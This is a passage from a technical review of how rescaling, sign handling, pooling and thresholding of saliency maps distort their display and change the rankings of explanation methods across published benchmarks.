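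Scaling can also distort a comparison between two classes. To check whether a method distinguishes two objects in one photograph, such as a cat and a dog, Smilkov's group scaled each class's map to the range 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. Suppose the dog map runs from 0 to 10, the cat map runs from 0 to 1, and a pixel has the values 5 and 0.8. The dog's score is more than six times as sensitive to this pixel, but after scaling the values are 0.5 and 0.8, so the cat's is higher. The scaled picture shows where each class's map is strong relative to its own range, but not which class's score is more sensitive to a pixel.

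Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that rescaling hides the overall size of a map's values, in their dispute with Adebayo and colleagues over maps from networks with random weights. As Sundararajan and Taly randomised more of the network, the score for the original digit collapsed and the sum of the integrated gradients values fell towards zero. The pictures stayed clearly visible because the program had scaled each one to its own minimum and maximum. They printed the sum under each picture so that readers could see the change.

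Adebayo's group scaled their maps to the range −1 to 1. They acknowledged that this could hide peculiarities of some methods, such as the sum property of integrated gradients, but argued that pictures usually can't show this property anyway and that losing it doesn't affect how people perceive them. They are right that nobody can add up hundreds of shades by eye, but scaling also removes differences in overall brightness between maps, which people can see.

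The shrinking sum does not show whether viewers would have noticed a difference. A map with one value of 500 and one of −500 adds up to zero but would look strong on any scale. Sundararajan and Taly reported the sums but not the typical size of the values, so we can't tell whether the maps from random networks would have looked fainter on a shared scale.

People may not read such pictures accurately. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) describes studies in which people rated how important each coloured word in a sentence seemed. The studies tested whether these ratings depended on factors unrelated to the colours, such as word or sentence length. The paper proposes correcting the colours for such biases or replacing them with bar charts, though bar charts are impractical for an image of 50,000 pixels.

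### How rescaling moves zero

Min-max scaling subtracts the map's smallest value and divides by the range. On a signed map, this moves zero to

−min / (max − min)

When a map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, zero ends up at 0.25 if the original values run from −1 to 3, and at 0.75 if they run from −3 to 1. On a grey scale, a pixel with no effect on the score is therefore dark grey in the first map and light grey in the second. The order of the steps also matters, for example in a map with the values −3, −1, 0 and 1.

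| Raw value | Min-max scaling only | Absolute value, then min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

With scaling alone, the pixel with the strongest effect is black, and the pixel with no effect is the second brightest. Taking the absolute value first, as the August benchmark does, avoids this. A milder version of the problem remains if no value is near zero. In a map of absolute values from 2 to 10, the pixel with the value 2 becomes black even though it has some effect.

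*Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) scales the maps from several methods to the range 0 to 1 and plots how often each value occurs. The values for the plain gradient and Grad-CAM cluster near 0, while those for two versions of LRP, which produces signed values, form a bell shape around 0.5. Before scaling, most LRP pixels were probably close to zero, and the largest positive and negative values were probably about equal in magnitude. After scaling, a reader could mistake these near-zero pixels for moderately important ones.

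The paper's own method gives exactly zero to 72 per cent of the pixels, and the histograms make it look much more selective than LRP. It is impossible to tell from the scaled values how much of this contrast comes from the method and how much from the shift in the zero point.

Other transformations shift the zero point less visibly. To average maps from different methods, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* first transforms each map's values to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keeping their order. The median of each map becomes 0, whatever it was before. If 30 per cent of a map's values are negative and the rest positive, a pixel with a value just above zero moves to about −0.52 and appears to count against the class.

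Binder and colleagues divided maps by the square root of the average squared value, which measures distance from zero, instead of the more common standard deviation, which measures distance from a map's average. They did this because zero means that the method estimates no contribution, while the average has no particular meaning as an explanation.

A diverging colour scale centred on zero solves the problem for display. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool that maps explanations of weather models onto a globe, detects signed values and uses such a scale for them by default. It uses a one-directional scale for values that are never negative.

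### One map at a time or a whole set

Dividing a whole set of maps by the same number preserves the differences in their overall magnitude. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* studies networks that detect disease and damage in photographs of barley grains. It shows one LRP map divided by four different values: its own maximum, the maximum over a set of maps, its own 99th percentile, and the 99th percentile over the set. The paper recommends the last of these, calculated separately for each method. If each map is scaled separately, the strongest pixel in every map has the same shade, and a grain that hardly affects the network looks as important as one with an obvious defect.

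*Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses a similar rule to hide the parts of an image that matter little to a feature inside a network. It collects the values of all maps in a set, takes a low percentile P₁ and a high percentile P₂, and scales each value u to

min( max( (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁), 0 ), 1 )

An image with no value above P₁ is entirely hidden. Some part of every image would show if the limits were computed separately for each image.

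*Expresso-AI* (2026), which studies networks that look for signs of depression in videos of faces, scales all frames of a clip together and excludes the top 2 per cent of the total from the range, much as Captum does for a single image. If each frame had its own scale, every frame would contain a bright spot, and a viewer could not tell which moments mattered. The maps also looked much smoother than those for still images, and the researchers attributed this to the shared scaling.

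Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, point out that a value of 2 in one image isn't guaranteed to be comparable to a value of 2 in another, because saliency methods compare pixels within an image. The sum property helps, since it ties the total to the model's output for that image, but the plain gradient doesn't have this property. When a score has levelled off, the gradient can be small everywhere, so on a shared scale the image the network classifies most confidently might have the faintest map.

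Pfau and colleagues measured how much skin-lesion classifiers rely on the ink that doctors use to mark a biopsy site. They averaged the importance of the inked pixels over many photographs. Two networks trained on different selections of images did not differ significantly in confidence (P = 0.67), but their saliency values differed (P < 0.0001). Pfau and colleagues concluded that researchers must normalise the values separately for each model, even when the models are equally confident. Dividing both networks' maps by the same number could make one network look more sensitive to ink merely because its values are larger overall.

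They also tried a measure that needs no scaling, the share of a map's highest-ranked pixels that fall on ink. This measure isn't distorted by differences in the size of the maps' values, but it can't show that a whole map is faint. The two measures gave similar results for Grad-CAM but not for the variant of gradient times input that they tested, so the finding that a network relies on ink more for some diagnoses than for others depends partly on which measure is used.

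Scaling limits can also come from reference images. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) maps where a network detects a concept, such as stripes, and sets the limits using example images that contain the concept and random images that mostly don't. In a test with small tags planted in images, one version of this rule gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error on two of the three tags. The network had not reliably learned the third tag, so its results can't be used to judge the scaling.

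A shared scale can hide the structure of weaker maps, especially when the values have heavy tails. If the cap for a set is 10 and one map's largest value is 0.5, that map's brightest pixel is 13 out of 255 and the map looks black, though its structure may be worth seeing. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) describes the same dilemma for maps of where people look in a photograph. Scaling each image separately makes a nearly even spread of glances look as "hot" as a sharp peak, while a shared scale makes the weaker patterns disappear.

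One proposal is to measure every value against a fixed reference, the density that would result if people looked everywhere equally often. Colours show how far a value exceeds the reference, up to a maximum. Contour lines mark fixed multiples of the reference, such as two, four and eight times if the chosen step is a factor of two. An even map looks pale and a peaked one looks strongly coloured, while the contours keep the smaller peaks readable.

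The method transfers only partly to gradients. A map of glances always adds up to 1, so it has no overall magnitude to lose. Dividing a gradient map by its own average would allow the same contours but would again remove its magnitude. A simpler solution is to scale each map separately and print the divisor beside it in the original units, as Sundararajan and Taly did with the sum. A reader who sees "cap: 10" beside one map and "cap: 0.5" beside another can study the detail in both and still know that the second is on a scale twenty times smaller.

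## Whether rankings of saliency methods survive a change of post-processing

Researchers compare saliency methods by comparing finished maps, so if they processed the maps differently, a gap between two scores may come from the processing instead of the methods. This happened by accident in Zaman and Belinkov's multilingual test. With mean pooling, the plain gradient seemed far better than guided backpropagation, but only because the gradient maps used absolute values while the others kept their signs. With the L2 norm, the two methods scored the same.

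### Which steps can change a score

A removal test uses only the order of the pixels, so any post-processing step that keeps the order leaves the result unchanged. Myana and colleagues point out that maps with very different magnitudes and amounts of noise can therefore get similar scores on insertion and deletion tests. Other measures also use the pixel values, or only the location of the highest one, so the same step can change the result of one measure but not another. The table covers removal tests, the Pointing Game (whether the highest pixel falls on the object) and the share of a map's total inside the object.

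| Step | Removal test | Pointing Game | Share inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by a positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Subtracting the map's smallest value | No effect | No effect | Can change |
| Squaring a map without negative values | No effect | No effect | Can change |
| Capping at a high percentile | Ties among the top pixels | Ties for the highest pixel | Can change |
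| Setting low values to zero | Ties among the low pixels | No effect | Can change |
| Taking absolute values of a signed map | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Changing the pooling rule | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Smoothing | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The effect of ties depends on how many pixels the test deletes at each step. A cap at the 99th percentile ties about 500 pixels in a typical map of about 50,000. A test that deletes 10 per cent of the pixels at a time removes all of these in its first step, so the ties don't matter. If it deletes 100 pixels at a time, the tied pixels have to be ordered some other way, such as by position in the image, for the first five steps. Setting negative values to zero has a larger effect, because if half the pixels are negative, the order of deletion is arbitrary for the second half of the test.

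Some tests take absolute values themselves, so a signed map and its absolute version get the same score. Sarpong and Commey describe a common one that removes the features with the largest magnitudes and measures the drop in the prediction. They also list a test that checks whether a map's values add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and for a reference. Taking absolute values or rescaling would make integrated gradients fail this test.

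Tests that compare sums of map values with changes in the score are also sensitive to signs. One such test, faithfulness correlation, uses random sets of pixels much as Ancona and colleagues did. Dividing a map by a constant or shifting all its values equally doesn't change the correlation, but taking absolute values can lower it sharply for a method whose signs are right. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the August 2026 benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, used absolute values throughout and found little difference between the methods on this measure. This may be partly because the signs were lost and partly because the benchmark used 20 random sets per image instead of the usual 100 to save time.

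### A trigger with a known position

Yang and colleagues studied the choice between absolute and original values on networks whose important pixels they knew in advance. To build their benchmark, BackX, they used a method that attackers use, adding a pattern called a trigger to some of the training images and changing their labels to a target class. A network trained on the mixture classifies ordinary images normally but gives the target class when the trigger is present.

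To score a saliency method, they computed its map for the target class on an image with the trigger. They then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the original image, which has no trigger. If the map is right, this repairs the image and the network goes back to the correct answer. Two measures follow:

- The attack success rate is the share of repaired images that the network still assigns to the target class. Lower is better.
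- Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the replaced ones. Higher is better.

The replacement pixels come from the same photograph, so the repaired images are closer to the training data than images with black patches.

The nine methods fall into three families. Grad-CAM and FullGrad rely on the network's internal activations. The gradient-based methods are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient map. The integration-based methods are integrated gradients and three variants that use other references or paths. The images came from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. To compare absolute with original values, Yang and colleagues replaced exactly as many pixels as the trigger covered and reported the difference between the two scores.

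All three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on all three datasets. This is probably because a trigger is lighter than the picture underneath in some places and darker in others, so the gradient can have either sign, as with the light and dark balls. The test does not favour absolute values by design, because the trigger always counts for the target class, and a method whose signs reliably tracked support would do no worse by keeping them.

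Grad-CAM's results hardly changed, even though Yang and colleagues had switched off the step that normally sets its negative values to zero. FullGrad's results fluctuated from one dataset to another. The integration-based methods depended less on absolute values when the images were darker on average. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the gradients along the path from the reference image to the real image fluctuate less when the two are close. Brightness is a plausible explanation but not an established one, because there were only three datasets and they also differ in image size and number of classes.

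For their final ranking, they used absolute values for the gradient-based methods and original values for the other two families. They computed the Grad-CAM and FullGrad maps from probabilities and the other methods' maps from class scores, because each family did better that way. They call this a consistent setup, and there is a good argument for it, since signed values would make the plain gradient look worse than it does in the form most people use.

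The settings were chosen by different criteria, however. The gradient-based methods got the setting that performed best, whereas the integration-based methods kept their signs so that their values would still add up to a difference in the model's score. Neither of the two measures above uses that sum, since both depend only on which pixels rank highest. The integration-based methods were therefore at a disadvantage on datasets where absolute values would have helped. Yang and colleagues also left out a recalibration step that had improved these methods on every dataset, on the grounds that it works only for this family.

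Yang and colleagues concluded that gradient-based and integration-based methods generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, with integration-based methods leading on traffic signs and gradient-based ones on CIFAR-10. The lead over Grad-CAM doesn't depend on how the sign is handled, since Grad-CAM scored about the same either way. The order of the other two families is less certain. Yang and colleagues published the changes in score but not a second ranking with the same setting for every method, so a reader can't tell whether the leader on CIFAR-10 would change. They also chose the settings on the same datasets they later used for the ranking.

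### Squares before averaging

In the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, squaring the gradients before averaging them greatly improved SmoothGrad and also changed how the three methods they tested it with ranked. They made 15 noisy copies of each image, computed a map for each copy with one of the methods, and averaged either the signed values or their squares. The table gives the accuracy of new networks trained on images without their top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels, so lower is better. A random ranking gives 38.1 on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and 68.4 on Food 101.

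| Underlying method | Birdsnap: single map | Birdsnap: signed average | Birdsnap: average of squares | Food 101: single map | Food 101: signed average | Food 101: average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 65.0 | 12.4 | 78.4 | 83.1 | 8.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 64.5 | 14.9 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 27.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 47.7 | 5.2 | 75.7 | 69.2 | 25.0 |

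On Birdsnap, the plain gradient ranks first of the three methods as a single map, last by a narrow margin after signed averaging, and second after squaring. On Food 101, it ranks second as a single map, last after signed averaging, and first after squaring. Integrated gradients is never first on either dataset. The best method therefore depends on the post-processing.

Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so higher accuracy means a better ranking. On Food 101, networks trained on the top 10 per cent of pixels reached 83.3 per cent accuracy with the signed SmoothGrad ranking, 78.8 with the plain gradient and 73.1 with the squared average. A random 10 per cent gave 68.1. The three methods came out in the opposite order in the removal test.

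The signed SmoothGrad results from the two tests partly explain this. Removing the top 90 per cent of pixels leaves the bottom 10 per cent, and networks trained on those reached 83.1 per cent accuracy, almost the same as with the top 10 per cent. Both ends of the signed ranking are therefore about equally informative, which fits the idea that strong negative gradients also mark useful pixels. With the squared average, accuracy is 73.1 per cent for the top 10 per cent of pixels and 8.3 per cent for the bottom 10 per cent, so the ranking separates useful pixels from useless ones. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the squared maps removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. A new network may be able to make out the whole photograph from scattered pixels, which it could not do from a solid patch.

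They considered the keeping test weaker because most methods scored within a narrow range on it. The removal test also has a weakness, as Srinivas and Fleuret note, because a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue.

The names of these methods make results harder to compare across papers. Hooker and colleagues report that the squared version, which the original SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe, was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. A researcher who ran that code and wrote "SmoothGrad" may have tested either version. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) credits "SmoothGrad Squared" to Hooker and colleagues but defines it as the square of the finished average. Squaring last ranks the pixels exactly as the absolute value of ordinary SmoothGrad does, so the large gains in the table aren't evidence about that version.

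### Brain scans

A large medical comparison reached the opposite result. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used about 45,000 MRI scans from the UK Biobank, a British health database, to build prediction tasks in which they knew where the relevant information was. For example, they took the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, and subtracted the part they could predict from measurements of other regions, so that a network could find the remaining quantity only in the caudate. When they blanked out that region and retrained the network, the share of variance it explained fell from 0.88 to 0.03.

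They processed every map in four steps:

1. They took absolute values, because the task was to find the relevant region, whatever the direction of its effect.
2. They smoothed the map with a filter 4 mm wide, so that a highlight just outside the region's border would cost less.
3. They divided the map by its 99th percentile.
4. They set everything below the 99th percentile to zero.

The main measure was the share of the map's total attribution that fell inside the correct region. SmoothGrad did consistently well, while Grad-CAM often missed the region and LRP highlighted many unrelated regions.

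Siegel and colleagues tried cut-offs at the 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, as well as no cut-off, and kept the 99th because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. To check whether this choice had favoured some methods, they then gave each method its own best cut-off on each task. The scores barely changed and the methods' ranking stayed the same.

This answers the complaint that the shared cut-off suited the winner best. It is a weaker test of whether the ranking depends on the cut-off, because the shared cut-off was already best for almost every method, so the two sets of scores came from nearly the same settings. To see what a larger change could do, suppose a map has 100 voxels, one of which is the correct region. Method A gives that voxel 10 and every other voxel 1. Method B gives 5 to that voxel and to four wrong ones, and 0 to the rest.

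| Method | Share in the correct voxel, no cut-off | Share in the correct voxel, cut-off at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B scores better than A without a cut-off, but A scores much better with one. Gradient maps of real scans resemble A, with a strong peak and faint noise everywhere, and Siegel and colleagues themselves write that SmoothGrad maps need smoothing and thresholding to be clear.

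A second measure gives better support for their ranking. They scored each brain region by the 99th percentile of the values inside it and counted how often the correct region came in the top three. Zeroing low values can create ties between regions under this measure, but it can't put a weaker region above a stronger one. On eight tasks, the correct region came in the top three for at least 99 per cent of scans with SmoothGrad, and for between 0 and 84 per cent with the usual form of Grad-CAM. A gap this wide is very unlikely to come from the cut-off. The pattern also held when they used a different type of network.

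Siegel and colleagues varied the handling of signs in only one experiment, which compared age predictions for patients with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people. In the LRP and Grad-CAM maps, the fluid-filled ventricles appeared to matter more to the network in patients, while in the SmoothGrad and gradient times input maps they appeared to matter less. The team kept only positive values at first, then repeated the comparison with absolute values and found similar patterns. The methods' disagreement therefore didn't come from the handling of signs, although the paper gives no numbers for the repeat.

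Siegel and colleagues' most striking claim is that popular saliency methods suit photographs and fail on brain scans. On 7,769 ImageNet photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse, reversing their order on the scans. But for the photographs they summed the colour channels, discarded negative values and used the 95th percentile, whereas for the scans they took absolute values and smoothed. Discarding negative values doesn't affect Grad-CAM, which has none, but SmoothGrad lost most of its score that way in Murphy and Shrestha's test on ResNet-50. The difference between photographs and scans may still explain most of the reversal, but the experiment can't separate it from the change in post-processing. Rerunning the photographs with absolute values would separate the two.

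### One recipe for every method

Processing every map identically removes this problem, but the shared processing can suit some methods better than others. This probably happens in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, whose 13 methods include VarGrad. VarGrad measures how much a pixel's gradient varies between noisy copies of an image. A variance is an average of squares, so VarGrad's values are on a squared scale, unlike those of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. Taking absolute values and rescaling the result to the range 0 to 1 doesn't remove this difference.

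On the Pointing Game, which ignores scale, SmoothGrad beat VarGrad on six of the eight networks and tied on another. When the methods were scored by the share of the map's total inside the object's outline, VarGrad won on seven networks and tied on the eighth. On ResNet-50, for example, VarGrad scored 0.58 and SmoothGrad 0.46. VarGrad also matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The benchmark presents this as a sign that Grad-CAM's lead on the Pointing Game was largely an artefact.

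Part of VarGrad's advantage may be an artefact too. Squaring raises the share whenever the highest values are already mostly on the object, as the CLEVR-XAI results showed. Taking the square root of VarGrad's values would put them on the same scale as the others without changing the order of the pixels, but the benchmark doesn't include that test. The Pointing Game also uses a box around the object as its target, while the share uses the object's exact outline, so the scale can't account for the whole difference.

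### When a ranking is likely to hold

Whether a ranking survives depends mostly on the size of the gap between methods. SmoothGrad's lead over Grad-CAM on brain scans, and LRP's lead in the CLEVR-XAI test under all six pooling rules, were large compared with the effects of processing. Rankings changed when methods were close together or when a processing step removed information that one method needed more than another. Murphy and Shrestha found that SmoothGrad beat integrated gradients when they ranked pixels by absolute value but lost when they used only positive values. On a signed task, FullGrad fell from first to last among four maps when its designers took absolute values, though scores varied widely between images.

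Rankings can depend as much on the evaluation measure as on the post-processing. In the Guided AbsoluteGrad experiments, taking absolute values improved insertion scores but worsened deletion scores, so a ranking by one of these tests doesn't predict the ranking by the other. Rankings also depend on the type of network. With the post-processing fixed, *Does Explainability Transfer?* found an average rank correlation of only 0.35 between rankings of methods on different networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A ranking on one network is therefore weak evidence about the ranking on another.

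### What a fair comparison needs

The most informative design is to test every method with every sign treatment and pooling rule that can affect the measure, and to report all the results. Readers can then see whether the same method ranks first under every setting. A removal test can leave out rescaling and squaring of unsigned maps, which keeps the number of combinations small. The maps need to be computed only once.

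Running such a grid with retraining tests takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants at five removal levels on three datasets and trained five networks for each case, or 1,350 networks in total. Each further variant would have added 75. When a full grid takes too much compute, a comparison can use one recipe for all methods or the best recipe for each. A shared recipe shows which method does best when people process maps in the usual way, while the best recipe for each method shows how well it can do after tuning.

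Tuning requires data separate from those used for the ranking, or at least a separate measure. Schwenke and Atzmueller used one measure to pick the best treatment of negative values for each of their 14 methods, then kept that treatment for all the other measures so that the reading of a map wouldn't change between them. The scores on the other measures are therefore fairer than those on the measure used for tuning. Each method also needs to be tuned over a similar number of settings.

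*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods on insertion and deletion tests is also highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. The choice of replacement interacts with the sign, since black replacements favour maps of positive values, as they did in Llorente and colleagues' test. A test that varies the sign but uses only black replacements could not separate the two effects. It should repeat the deletion with at least one other replacement, such as a blurred copy of the image, and use the same output (class score or probability) for every method.
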